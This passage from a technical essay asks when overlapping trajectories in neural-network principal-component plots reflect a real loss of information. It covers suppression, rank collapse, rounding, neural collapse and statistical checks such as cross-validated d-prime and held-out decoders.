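Strong connections often produce the kind of shrinking that the eigenvalue of −19 causes along w. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, Wan and Rosenbaum (2026) studied the same linear equation with a weight matrix made of one strong mode and weak random connections. They gave the strong mode an eigenvalue of about −10 and supplied noise of equal strength in every direction. A symmetric mode this strong has to be negative in a stable network, since a positive one would make the activity grow without limit.

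Although the network had a single dominant mode, its activity was spread over almost as many principal components as the input. Along the mode, however, the variance was more than 132 times smaller than in a random direction, and the last principal component lay within 8 degrees of the mode. A steady input along the mode produced a response more than 11 times smaller than a random input did, close to the gain of 1/11 that the formula 1/(1 − λ) gives. Wan and Rosenbaum call this low-rank suppression. It occurs because the recurrent input grows until it nearly cancels the external input along that direction, so little activity remains.

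Two inputs that differ along a suppressed direction are an example of case B. They differ in the last component, which ordinary plots leave out, and whether that difference remains detectable depends on how much noise enters later.

This can happen without a large negative eigenvalue. In a second network, Wan and Rosenbaum used a mode whose input and output directions were at right angles. All the eigenvalues were moderate, but inputs close to the mode's output direction still produced responses more than 13 times smaller than random inputs did. The mode also turned activity along its input direction into much larger activity along its output direction, and one principal component held over 40% of the variance while every other held less than 2%. Strengthening a single one-way mode can therefore have the same effect on a plot as case B, with amplified activity dominating the leading axis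 and another difference becoming too small to see.

The same suppression occurred in a model of cortex with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. Inputs that drove all the units in each population equally produced responses more than 13 times smaller than random inputs did. *Imbalanced amplification* (Ebsch and Rosenbaum, 2018) describes the opposite effect, in which the circuit amplifies its input because some patterns of connection prevent excitation and inhibition from cancelling locally. A perturbation that disturbs the balance could therefore reveal a difference between the two inputs that the intact network had suppressed, or make activity common to both inputs dominate the plot.

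The theory of low-rank suppression assumes a network near a stable steady state with no eigenvalues close to 1, so it does not cover the amplified directions in cases A and B. Wan and Rosenbaum note that eigenvalues near 1 can produce low-dimensional activity by a different mechanism. An altered network can have both amplifying and suppressing eigenvalues, as case B does. The leading components then reflect the amplification and do not show the suppression.

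## When converging trajectories do lose information

Case B was an invented example in which altered weights shrank the difference between two inputs until later noise hid it. Real networks lose information in similar ways and in a few others. The word "collapse" doesn't reliably identify these losses, because researchers use it for at least four changes in hidden activity, only one of which usually makes two inputs harder to tell apart.

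### Four meanings of "collapse"

The formula for d-prime, d′² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, distinguishes the four. It depends only on the difference δ between the class means and the noise covariance Σ within each class.

| Change in the activity | Effect on δ and Σ | Effect on separability |
|---|---|---|
| Variance concentrates in a few directions | Possibly none along δ | Can stay the same |
| Different inputs converge | δ shrinks | Falls, unless the noise shrinks as much |
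| Repeats of one input or class converge | Σ shrinks | Rises, unless the classes converge as fast |
| Activity spans fewer dimensions | Depends on which dimensions vanish | One dimension is enough for two inputs, but many inputs lose groupings |

Suppose the mean responses to two inputs lie 2 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Then d-prime is 2, and the best linear decoder is right on 84% of trials. If a perturbation halves the distance, d-prime falls to 1 and accuracy to 69%. If it halves the noise, d-prime rises to 4 and accuracy to 98%. If it halves both, d-prime stays at 2. In all three cases, some points move closer together in a plot with fixed axis limits.

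The same activity can count as "repeats converging" or "inputs converging", depending on the question. When a network trained to recognise animals gives every photograph of a cat nearly the same hidden state, it separates cats from dogs better but may no longer separate one cat from another.

### One fixed point for every input

A fixed point is a state that the network never leaves once it is there, and it is attracting if nearby trajectories move towards it. Settling at a fixed point loses information about the input when two inputs lead to the same point. This typically happens after the inputs have ended, when the network has to remember which one it received. In the ten-unit network of the previous section, settling didn't lose this information because each constant input had its own fixed point, and a decoder could use the distance between them.

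A single unit that feeds back onto itself is enough to show it:

h(t) = tanh( w h(t−1) )

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With w = 1.5, the unit has two attracting fixed points, at about +0.86 and −0.86. Its activity settles at the upper one if the input leaves it positive and at the lower one if the input leaves it negative, so the unit stores the sign. If a perturbation cuts w to 0.9, both of these fixed points disappear and only the one at 0 remains. Trajectories that start at +0.86 and −0.86 are then less than 0.01 apart after 50 steps. The switch happens at w = 1, so if w is already close to 1, a change of a few percent is enough to cause it.

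Even so, convergence loses information only through noise or rounding, as with any shrinking difference. Tanh never maps two different numbers to the same number, so with exact arithmetic and no noise, the activity would stay positive for one input and negative for the other forever. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 at every step, d-prime after 50 steps would be at most about 0.02, and the best reader would do barely better than chance.

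### Lyapunov exponents and fading memory

In larger networks the usual measure of convergence is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the average rate at which a small distance d between two trajectories grows or shrinks while both receive the same input:

d(t) ≈ d(0) e^(λt)

A linear network that multiplies the difference between two inputs by 0.95 at every step, like the one in the earlier memory example, has an exponent of about −0.05. A positive exponent means chaos, in which tiny differences grow until they are as large as the activity allows. A network has as many exponents as units, each for a different direction of change. If even the largest is negative, the effect of any past input eventually dies away, and the network has what theorists call fading memory. (While the inputs still differ, they keep pushing the trajectories apart, so a negative exponent doesn't stop a network from telling apart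 the inputs it is receiving now.)

How long a fading memory remains readable depends on the noise. Suppose the same linear network adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step. The noise accumulates until its standard deviation levels off at 0.32. If two inputs leave the activity 1 apart, d-prime is 3.1 at first, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.24 after 50, and accuracy falls from 94% to 71% to 55%. Reducing the noise tenfold would make the memory last only 45 steps longer.

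Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 256 units to compare the frequencies of two noisy waves separated by a delay. During the delay the activity oscillated, and the size of the oscillation encoded the first frequency. When the researchers left out the second wave and let the network keep running, the trajectories for all frequencies ended up on the same loop, and the memory of the first frequency was lost. This took about a dozen times longer than the delay in the task. The network answered correctly on over 95% of trials when the frequencies were far enough apart, even though its trajectories were already approaching the same loop.

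Convergence also protected the memory in the same network. After a disturbance, activity quickly returned to the surface on which the slow oscillation took place, and this return removed the noise. Only the much slower drift along that surface erased the frequency.

A loop might still preserve some information about earlier inputs in the timing of trajectories along it. Differences in timing neither grow nor shrink, so two inputs could leave the network at different points of the same cycle. Ichikawa and Kaneko counted a trajectory as having reached the loop when its state nearly repeated after one period, a test that can't detect these differences.

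### Silenced and saturated units

Rectification, which replaces negative sums with zero, can remove a difference in a single step. Suppose a unit's summed input averages 3 for one input and 1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A decoder reading that unit identifies the input correctly on 84% of trials. A perturbation then strengthens inhibition and lowers both averages by 4, to −1 and −3. The unit is now active on 16% of trials with the first input and 0.1% of trials with the second. The best rule is now to guess the first input when the unit is active and the second when it is not, which is correct on 58% of trials. Noise preserves this small difference, because without it the unit would never be active and would carry no information about the input.

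The hidden state as a whole loses the difference between the inputs only if every unit in which they differ drops to zero. The same perturbation may push other units above zero for the first time, and those units can reveal differences that the intact network had suppressed.

Saturation is more gradual. The function tanh is almost flat for large sums, so it compresses differences between them. Sums of 5 and 6 give outputs of 0.99991 and 0.99999, which differ by about 0.00008. These are distinct in 32-bit arithmetic, where the numbers just below 1 are only about 0.00000006 apart. In the standard 16-bit format, the spacing just below 1 is about 0.0005, so both outputs round to exactly 1, as does the output for any sum above about 4.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output rounds to 1 only for sums above about 9.

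A perturbation can push a unit into this range by scaling up its weights. Sums of 0.5 and 0.6 give outputs 0.07 apart, a difference 16 bits can easily represent. Multiplying the weights by ten turns the sums into 5 and 6, whose outputs round to the same value. Other units' outputs may still differ, though.

It matters where the rounding takes place. Researchers sometimes run a network in 32 bits but store its hidden states in 16 bits to save space. If this rounding erases a difference between two states, only the stored copy loses it, so any decoder trained on that copy will fail on a distinction the network can still use.

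### Tokens that become alike in transformers

Transformers have a form of collapse of their own. Their attention layers compute each token's new state as a weighted average of information from the tokens in the text, and repeated averaging makes the tokens more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network that has only attention layers. They stacked the token states of one text into a matrix X and measured its residual, which is what remains after subtracting the single state closest to all of them. For one attention head per layer, and with suitable ways of measuring size,

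residual after the layer ≤ c × (residual before the layer)³

where c depends on the weights. If c is 1 and the residual starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. All rows of the matrix become the same, so its rank falls to one, which is why the effect is called rank collapse.

Dong and colleagues tested three trained language models (BERT, Albert and XLNet) on passages from Wikipedia biographies. With skip connections (also called residual connections), the models' token representations stayed distinct. When the researchers removed those connections, the representations in all three models quickly became alike. The small feedforward networks between the attention layers didn't appear to help keep them distinct, but Dong and colleagues warn that removing the skip connections also gave those networks inputs unlike any in their training.

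They also trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along two arcs of a circle, then ran it on its own predictions. With a small hidden layer and no skip connections or feedforward layers, the two paths merged. Projection could not have caused this collapse, because the points had only two coordinates and the plot showed both.

Rank collapse is a loss of differences between tokens within one text. The state those tokens come to share can still vary from one text to another, so a decoder might be able to identify the text even though the model would have trouble treating different positions differently.

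Later work refined the explanation. Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, proved that an attention layer with a skip connection raises the rank of almost every input whose rank is below the maximum, even without feedforward layers. The added variation may be tiny, though, because rank counts every dimension of variation, however small. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, found that the position of the normalisation step, which rescales the states, also matters in untrained networks. Rank collapses with depth if normalisation comes after the skip connection rejoins the layer's output, as in the original transformer, but levels off if it comes before the layer. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) followed 48-layer networks of the original type as they collapsed during training. The training signal to the earlier layers almost vanished,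 which helps explain why further training didn't repair the networks.

### Texts that differ by less than the rounding

The states a model computes for different texts can also converge. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final-token states get arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. This matters because the model predicts the next token from the final token's state.

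Averaging again causes the loss. An attention head that gives equal weight to n tokens outputs their average value. If that value is 1 for every token except a single zero early in the text, the average is 1 − 1/n, compared with 1 for a text without the zero. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, numbers just below 1 are 1/256 apart, so the two averages round to the same number once n exceeds 512. In a 32-bit format, this would happen only with more than 33 million tokens.

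Barbero and colleagues measured the distance between the language model Gemma 7B's states for a string of ones and for the same string with an extra one. The distance was close to the limit of machine precision when the string was about 50 digits long. The states also converged when the digits varied, but at greater lengths. Inserting a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. When Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits.

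Results from 2025 seem to suggest that converging trajectories do not lose information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with smooth components, random starting weights and ordinary training gives every prompt a different final-token state, with probability one. The proof treats the distance between two prompts' states as a function of the weights. Because this function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states.

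They also compared every pair of states from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no two identical. Their algorithm recovered the exact text of all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small's states at every position in one layer.

The proof covers starting weights drawn from any distribution with a density. Adding continuous random noise to every weight of a trained network gives the weights such a distribution, so the noise should leave the final states of different prompts distinct, however badly it damages the output. The proof doesn't cover pruning or rank reduction, because they set weights to special values. For example, a transformer whose attention weights were all pruned to zero would give the same final state to any two prompts of equal length that ended in the same token.

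The two sets of results are compatible. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the tests used ordinary text and code, whereas Barbero and colleagues chose repetitive strings and examined the effect of rounding. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) tested some intermediate cases in Llama and Qwen models. No prompts in the sample collided at full precision or with activity rounded to 8 bits, but some did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The pairs that were hardest to tell apart also moved closer together as the texts grew longer. Even without collisions, having distinct states is a weak form of separability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest first-layer distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001, and noise much larger than that would make the pair practically indistinguishable in that layer.

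### Repeats that converge while classes separate

Training often makes activity collapse in a useful way. In *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, Goudar and Buonomano (2018) trained recurrent networks to write a digit after receiving a recording of it being spoken. They trained the hidden units to follow one target trajectory for each digit, regardless of the speaker. In principal component plots of the untrained network, the trajectories for "six" and "eight" filled large neighbouring regions. After training, the trajectories for each digit ran through a narrow tube, and the tubes were further apart.

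Distances in the full hidden state confirmed the plots. Training brought repeats of the same digit closer together while different digits stayed far apart. Another network judged 98.7% of the written digits correct on recordings not used in training. When the researchers trained only the output weights, it judged 20% correct, because the hidden activity was chaotic during writing and amplified small differences between recordings of the same word. Diverging trajectories can therefore harm separability as much as converging ones.

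Separability also depended on the strength of the input. In the untrained network, stronger input reduced the distances both within and between digits, until the input overrode the network's own dynamics. With very weak input, the distances within and between digits were about equally large. Training made this activity occupy fewer dimensions, but it made the digits easier to tell apart only at intermediate input strengths.

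Image classifiers show the same pattern in a purer form. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven sets of images and continued training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. The states in the last hidden layer then converged to one point per class, and these points became equally far from one another, in the most widely spaced arrangement possible. During this process, which Papyan and colleagues called neural collapse, the networks became more accurate on new images and more resistant to deliberately misleading ones.

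With ten classes, complete neural collapse leaves ten equally spaced points, which span nine dimensions. All nine have the same variance, so the choice of the first two principal components is arbitrary, and a plot of them contains only 2/9 of the variance, or 22%. An unlucky but valid choice of axes separates three of the classes from the rest and puts the other seven on the same spot. In the full hidden state, those seven are as far apart as any others, with no variation within each class.

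Neural collapse is clearest on training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it fails on test images, so the network's states for new images still vary within a class.

Even on the training images, a cluster that looks like a point may have structure inside it. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a standard image set into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network on only the merged labels. A component plot of the last hidden layer showed five clusters. They then split each cluster into two groups without using the original labels. A linear classifier trained on these groups identified the original ten classes in new images with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The finer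 structure remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

Yang and colleagues found the effect in two families of network but not in a third, VGG. When they used natural groups of similar classes instead of arbitrary pairs, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though both mixtures stayed apart from less similar classes. The evidence for this mixing is a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a nonlinear method designed to keep neighbouring points together, so a suitable decoder might still separate the crabs from the lobsters.

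### Errors with the parts still decodable

Neural activity sometimes preserves the individual facts about an input but loses their combination. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. They measured the dimension of the activity by counting how many groupings of the task conditions a linear classifier could produce. That number fell on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, even though decoders could still identify the objects.

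If one neuron signals the first object, another signals the second, and others add the two signals, a linear readout can identify either object but can't compute an exclusive-or of the two. Computing it requires neurons that respond to particular combinations of objects. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* illustrates how even one such neuron adds a dimension to the population's responses. So when responses to combinations weaken, the number of groupings a linear readout can separate drops before its ability to identify each object does.

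Later studies support parts of this account. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to turn left or right depending on a combination of two visual cues. On error trials, neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the combination. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, a model network received increasingly noisy input. Units that responded to complex combinations lost their selectivity sooner than units that responded to single variables, and performance fell along with the selectivity for combinations.

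Task variables can become harder to distinguish without a drop in dimension, however. *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning* reports that when trained mice made mistakes, their cortical activity distinguished the task variables less well, though its dimension barely changed. Error and correct trials also differ in uncontrolled factors such as the animal's attention, so none of these recordings proves that the change in activity caused the mistakes.

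### The argument from noise

There is a good argument for treating overlap in the plot as a loss of information, even without identifying any of these mechanisms. Every real reader is noisy, and a difference much smaller than the noise can't affect what the reader does. The components that a plot leaves out have little variance, so any differences along them are small. The inputs may still differ in principle, but no reader could use the difference.

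The argument correctly describes case B and fading memory, and also the strings of ones if rounding counts as noise. Its first premise is less helpful than it looks, because the amount of noise varies enormously. Nerve cells are noisy, but an artificial network without random elements passes its activity on exactly, apart from rounding. In 32-bit floating point, numbers near 10 are about a millionth apart, so a difference of 0.01 between two inputs is about ten thousand times the spacing.

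A small variance does not imply a small signal. A component's variance share measures its variance relative to the other components, but a reader's ability to tell the trajectories apart depends on how large their difference is relative to the noise along that component. In the earlier two-axis example, the second axis held 0.3% of the variance and had a d-prime of 10. If the reader adds its own noise on that axis with a standard deviation of 0.1, as large as the network's own noise there, d-prime falls only to 7.1. It falls to 1 only when the standard deviation of the reader's noise reaches 1.

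Converging trajectories do lose information when the largest activity sets the size of the errors in reading the others. Some methods of compressing a network round all units on one common scale, which must be wide enough for the most active unit. If axis 1 and axis 2 are each a single unit, a 4-bit scale might run from −28 to 28 in steps of 4 to cover axis 1. The two inputs average −0.5 and +0.5 on axis 2, and both round to zero. In such a network, a small variance share is a warning that information may be lost, and a few massive activations can make the steps coarse for all the other units.

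The argument also treats each small difference separately, but a reader can combine many of them. Suppose two inputs shift the activity of each of 10,000 units by 0.01 noise standard deviations. A reader of one unit is right on 50.2% of trials, which is nearly useless. If the noise is independent across units, the squared d-primes add up:

d′² = 10,000 × 0.01² = 1

Together, the units therefore separate the inputs by one standard deviation, so the best reader is right on 69% of trials. The difference between the inputs accounts for only 0.0025% of the total variance, and PCA would need more than about 160,000 independent hidden states before its first component began to align with that difference.

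Noise that the units share can defeat this pooling. If every pair of units has a noise correlation of ρ and all the units shift the same way, then for N units with a shift of s each

d′² = N s² / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a noise correlation of 0.01 between units, d-prime falls from 1 to 0.1 and accuracy falls to 52%. Adding units barely helps, because d-prime cannot exceed s/√ρ, which here is also 0.1. If half of the units shift up and half shift down, the shared noise cancels when the reader subtracts one half from the other, and d-prime returns to 1.

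How much information shared noise destroys depends on whether it moves the units in the same pattern as the difference between the inputs. Noise that arrives with the input often does. As Goudar and Buonomano point out, each input channel of their network feeds many units, so a fluctuation in one channel reaches all of them. It arrives through the same weights as a real change in the sound would, and a decoder that uses only the current hidden state can't average it away by including more units.

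## Checks that tell hidden separation from lost separation

Trajectories can overlap in a component plot because of a harmless change of axes or a real loss of information, so a researcher who sees overlap has to check the full hidden state. The states saved for the plot are enough for most of these checks, as long as the intact and altered networks received the same inputs under the same noise. Repeats of each input also have to vary. In a network without random elements, every repeat produces the same trajectory, so the researcher has to introduce variation, for instance by using different recordings of the same word or adding noise of a stated size.

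### Noise-scaled distances

The quickest check is to compute d-prime from all the units at each time step, before and after the perturbation. Computing it directly from the difference between the average states for the two inputs gives an overestimate, because averages over a limited number of trials still contain noise, and squaring the difference stops positive and negative noise from cancelling out. With N units and n trials per input, squared d-prime is too large by 2N/n on average, even if the researcher knows the noise covariance exactly. With 150 units and 50 trials per input, the excess is 6, so two inputs with identical distributions of states would seem to have a d-prime of about 2.4, which corresponds to 89% accuracy.

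An ordinary squared distance, with no noise scaling, is too large by 2/n times the total noise variance. A perturbation that amplifies noise can therefore seem to push the inputs apart. In the ten-unit network, with 50 trials per input, the average measured squared distance would rise from 4.2 before the perturbation to 5.2 in case B, although the true value falls from 4 to 0.01.

Cross-validation removes the bias. Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, describe the method for brain imaging. In its simplest form, the researcher splits the trials into two halves, computes the difference between the average states separately in each half, and multiplies one by the other:

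estimated d′² = δ₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ₂

Each of the two differences is the true difference δ plus an error. The errors in the two halves are independent, so every term in the product that contains an error averages to zero, which leaves δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With more than two parts, each part is paired in turn with the average of the others.

Individual distance estimates can be negative. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) points out that the estimates for two identical inputs fall symmetrically around zero, so rounding the negative ones up to zero brings the bias back. Diedrichsen and colleagues also show that larger distances have larger sampling errors, so the intact and altered networks need separate error bars.

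The formula requires the inverse of the noise covariance, and the usual estimate has no inverse when units outnumber trials. A common remedy is to shrink the matrix towards its diagonal:

Σ_shrunk = h × (Σ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero) + (1 − h) × Σ

According to Diedrichsen and colleagues, values of h around 0.4 usually work well for brain imaging. In an altered network, the same setting can hide the separation the researcher is looking for. Suppose the amplified directions a and b in case A each spread evenly over all ten units. Every unit then has a noise variance of about 13, and shrinkage with h = 0.4 raises the noise variance used in the formula for direction w from 0.5 to 5.5. The reported d-prime drops from 2.83 to 0.85, although the inputs are as separable as before. In an artificial network, running more trials is the better solution. Failing that, the researcher can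 use the shrunken matrix only to choose a direction, then measure the gap and the noise along that direction on new trials.

### Decoders trained before and after

D-prime misses any difference that doesn't show up in the class means, and its value depends on an estimated covariance. A well-designed decoder avoids both problems. The researcher trains one decoder on the states of all the units in the intact network and another on those in the altered network, then tests each on held-out trials.

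Accuracy on the training trials can't show whether separation survived when units outnumber trials. By Cover's counting theorem, a flat boundary in 150 dimensions can produce every possible labelling of 100 points in general position, so a linear decoder would fit even random labels perfectly. With 302 trials, it could still fit half of all possible labellings perfectly.

The test trials have to be independent of the training trials. Neighbouring time steps in one trial have nearly the same hidden state, so all the time steps of a trial belong on the same side of the split. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution when decoding which of eleven languages a maths problem was written in. They kept all translations of a problem on the same side of the split, so that no test problem appeared in the training data.

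To get a baseline, the researcher shuffles the labels between whole trials and reruns the entire procedure, perhaps a thousand times, which gives the range of accuracies that chance alone produces. Shuffling also exposes leaks between the training and test sets. If both sets contain time steps from the same trial, the decoder can match those steps and score above 50% even on shuffled labels.

Sample sizes have to match because decoders improve with more training data. For a linear decoder that knows the noise covariance but has to estimate the class means from n trials each, accuracy on new trials is roughly

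Φ( d′² / (2 √(d′² + 2N/n)) )

With 150 units and a d-prime of 2, this gives a decoding accuracy of 82% for 500 trials per input, 74% for 50 and 69% for 25, compared with 84% for the best possible linear decoder. If a researcher analyses only trials with correct output, as Wierda and colleagues did, a perturbation that harms performance leaves fewer trials, which lowers decoding accuracy even if d-prime hasn't changed.

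Most decoders also include a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. If a perturbation shrinks every state to a twentieth of its size, a decoder needs weights twenty times as large to give the same answers, and a penalty on squared weights becomes 400 times as large. The decoder may then do badly only because the penalty keeps its weights too small. Choosing the penalty separately for each network, using only training trials, reduces this problem, as does rescaling the activity.

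The remaining comparison is with a nonlinear decoder, because a linear one can completely miss an exclusive-or arrangement. *Model Internal Sleuthing* measured how much small networks with 64 hidden units gained over linear decoders after correcting for memorisation. A negative gain suggests that the extra flexibility went into fitting accidental patterns. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025), linear decoders slightly outperformed nonlinear ones on brain recordings reduced to three dimensions, probably because the nonlinear ones overfitted. With more dimensions, the two performed almost equally well. A nonlinear decoder's failure is therefore poor evidence that separation has been lost if the decoder had few trials to learn from.

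A linear decoder can detect separation that a principal component plot doesn't show. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) examined a language model's hidden states for several kinds of statement, including paradoxes and contradictions. The kinds did not form separate clusters in two-component plots, but a linear decoder could still recover information about coherence. At one layer, the first component accounted for 92.2% of the variance and was almost perfectly correlated with the length of the hidden-state vector. Scaling all states to the same length reduced its share to 26.1%.

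Failure to decode is weaker evidence than success. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result from a linear probe shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the place where the researcher looked. The researcher can test the decoder by adding a known artificial difference, say with a d-prime of 1, to the altered network's states and seeing whether the decoder detects it. If it doesn't, its failure on the real inputs is little evidence that the separation is lost.

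### Accuracy against the number of components

If the inputs are still separable, the researcher next finds out which components distinguish them. They train decoders on the first component alone, then on the first two, and so on up to the full set, and plot accuracy on new trials against the number of components used. They also train a decoder on only the components that the original plot left out.

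In the intact ten-unit network, accuracy is 92% with the first component and stays at 92% as more are added. In case A, accuracy is 50% with one or two components and 92% with three. A decoder that uses only the eight components outside the plot also reaches 92%. In case B, the direction w has the least variance, so accuracy stays at chance through nine components and rises only to 54% with the tenth.

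Real networks sometimes show an equally sudden change. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) plotted a language model's hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts, and a flat boundary could separate them once the plot included the third component. The change can also be gradual. *State of Mind* (2026) tested a model of brain activity with a 2,048-dimensional hidden state. A linear decoder needed 12 components to reach half of its full score on two measures, 48 to reach 80%, and about 100 to reach 90%. On one measure, the top 32 components scored 4.0% and random subspaces of the same size scored 1.5%, so the leading components contained more than their share of the information.

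Keeping only a moderate number of principal components often barely changes accuracy. In three image classifiers, *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) kept 14 to 16 of 512 components, enough for 95% of the variance, and accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) found that a simple linear probe did about as well with 64 components as with the full hidden state. These results support using PCA to compress data before decoding, but they don't support two-component plots, because even the image classifiers needed at least seven times as many components and a perturbation can change the order of the components in any network.

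The components have to come from the training trials only. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on brain recordings, warns that data reduction can produce inflated accuracies that don't carry over to new data. Later components also need rescaling before decoding, because a penalty on the decoder's weights would otherwise suppress them.

### Angles between the old and new axes

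Principal angles measure how far the plotted subspace has turned. Let V₁ hold the first k components of the intact network as unit-length columns, and V₂ those of the altered network. The singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of k angles. The smallest angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. The subspaces coincide when all the angles are zero. When all are 90 degrees, a pattern confined to one subspace does not show up in the other.

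Large angles between planes occur without any perturbation when several components have nearly equal variance, because sampling error determines their order and direction. In the intact ten-unit network, only the first component is well defined, so comparing planes would mostly measure sampling error. Fitting components separately to two halves of the trials from the same network shows how large the angles are when nothing has changed. At the other extreme, the squared cosines of the angles between two random planes in a 150-unit network average 2/150, which corresponds to about 83 degrees.

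The angle between the old and new first components is 90 degrees in case A, 90 degrees in case B and 80 degrees for the rotation, so it doesn't distinguish hidden separation from lost separation. It does help to explain an overlap that appears on one set of axes and not on the other. For that purpose it is more informative to ask how much of the difference δ between the inputs lies in the plotted plane:

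captured share = |Vᵀδ|² / |δ|²

Punglia and colleagues used this measure on the differences between translations of the same problem. At one layer, 100 directions chosen to follow those differences captured 74.0% of the differences' squared length, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions. Ordinary principal components, fitted without language labels, sometimes captured more than directions built from the language averages.

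The captured share has the same bias as uncorrected distances. In case A, the plotted plane contains none of the true difference, but with 50 trials per input, noise along a and b accounts for about 5.0 of the measured squared distance of 9.2. The plane would therefore seem to capture 55% of the difference. Multiplying differences from separate halves of the data corrects this bias, as it does for d-prime.

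Some researchers avoid the problem of changing axes by fitting a single set. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) fitted one PCA to all the settings it compared, so differences between panels couldn't come from different projections. It also computed its separation measures in the full space before projecting. Pooled axes can still omit the difference, as they do in case A, but the full-space measures don't depend on the axes.

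### Projections that use the labels

When the inputs are known to be separable, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) can show the separation in a plot. It finds the directions along which the variance between class means is largest relative to the variance within classes. For two inputs there is only one such direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which also defines d-prime. For K inputs there are at most K − 1, and they are the leading eigenvectors of Σ⁻¹ multiplied by the covariance of the class means. In case A, LDA would find w, and the plot would show two clouds 2.83 standard deviations apart.

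With too few trials, LDA shows clear separation even when the network does not separate the inputs. If 150 units and 100 trials are in general position, there is a direction that projects every training trial for one input onto a single point and every training trial for the other onto a different point. This happens even with random labels. A plot of LDA directions should therefore show only trials that were not used to choose them.

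Demixed PCA separates the activity by cause before it looks for components. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, start from average activity X and split it into parts, such as X_t, which changes over time in the same way for every stimulus, and X_s, which depends on the stimulus. For each part they look for two matrices, a decoder D that reduces the full activity to a few components and an encoder F that rebuilds the part from them. For two parts, the method minimises

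|X_s − F_s D_s X|² + |X_t − F_t D_t X|²

Ordinary PCA instead minimises the error in rebuilding X as a whole, so its components mix the causes together.

The researchers applied demixed PCA to 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that compared the frequencies of two vibrations. About 90% of the variance in the averaged activity did not depend on the stimulus or decision. Even so, demixed PCA found separate components for the stimulus and the decision, and the researchers could read both from single trials for parts of the task. Together, the demixed components explained almost as much variance as ordinary principal components. One component carried information about the first vibration during that vibration, another during the delay and a third during the second vibration, so no single axis would have shown this information throughout.

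Demixed PCA works on averages, so its components can make a tiny difference look large, as automatic axis limits do with the trial averages in case B. Projecting single held-out trials onto the same component, as Kobak and colleagues did to test their components, would show how much the inputs overlap.

Searching for the best direction also reveals little about typical ones. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two long, parallel clouds of points. One projection separates them perfectly, but as the clouds get longer, more of the other projections mix them. A decoder trained on few examples may miss the direction that separates the clouds, so two networks with the same d-prime can differ in how easily a decoder learns to separate their inputs.

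### Choosing among many planes

A researcher who looks through ordinary component planes until the trajectories separate is also using the labels to search. Elman's network had 70 hidden units and therefore 70 components, which make 70 × 69 / 2 = 2,415 pairs. If a researcher tested every pair at the usual 5% level on activity that contained no information about the input, about 121 would seem to separate the inputs.

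Even if none of the 2,415 planes separated the two inputs, the best of them would look convincing by chance. Suppose a decoder for each plane is tested on the same 40 trials, half for each input. If the results were independent, the best plane would more often than not classify at least 31 of the 40 correctly, or 78%. Planes that share a component give related results, so the true figure is somewhat lower. The researcher can measure it directly by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole search, then compare the best accuracy from the real labels with the best from each shuffled search.

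A simpler solution is to choose the plane on one set of trials and measure the separation on another. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* plots components 4 to 6, partly because decoders did well on them. That is a sensible way to find an informative view, and it would be circular only if the plot were used as the evidence that the classes were separable.

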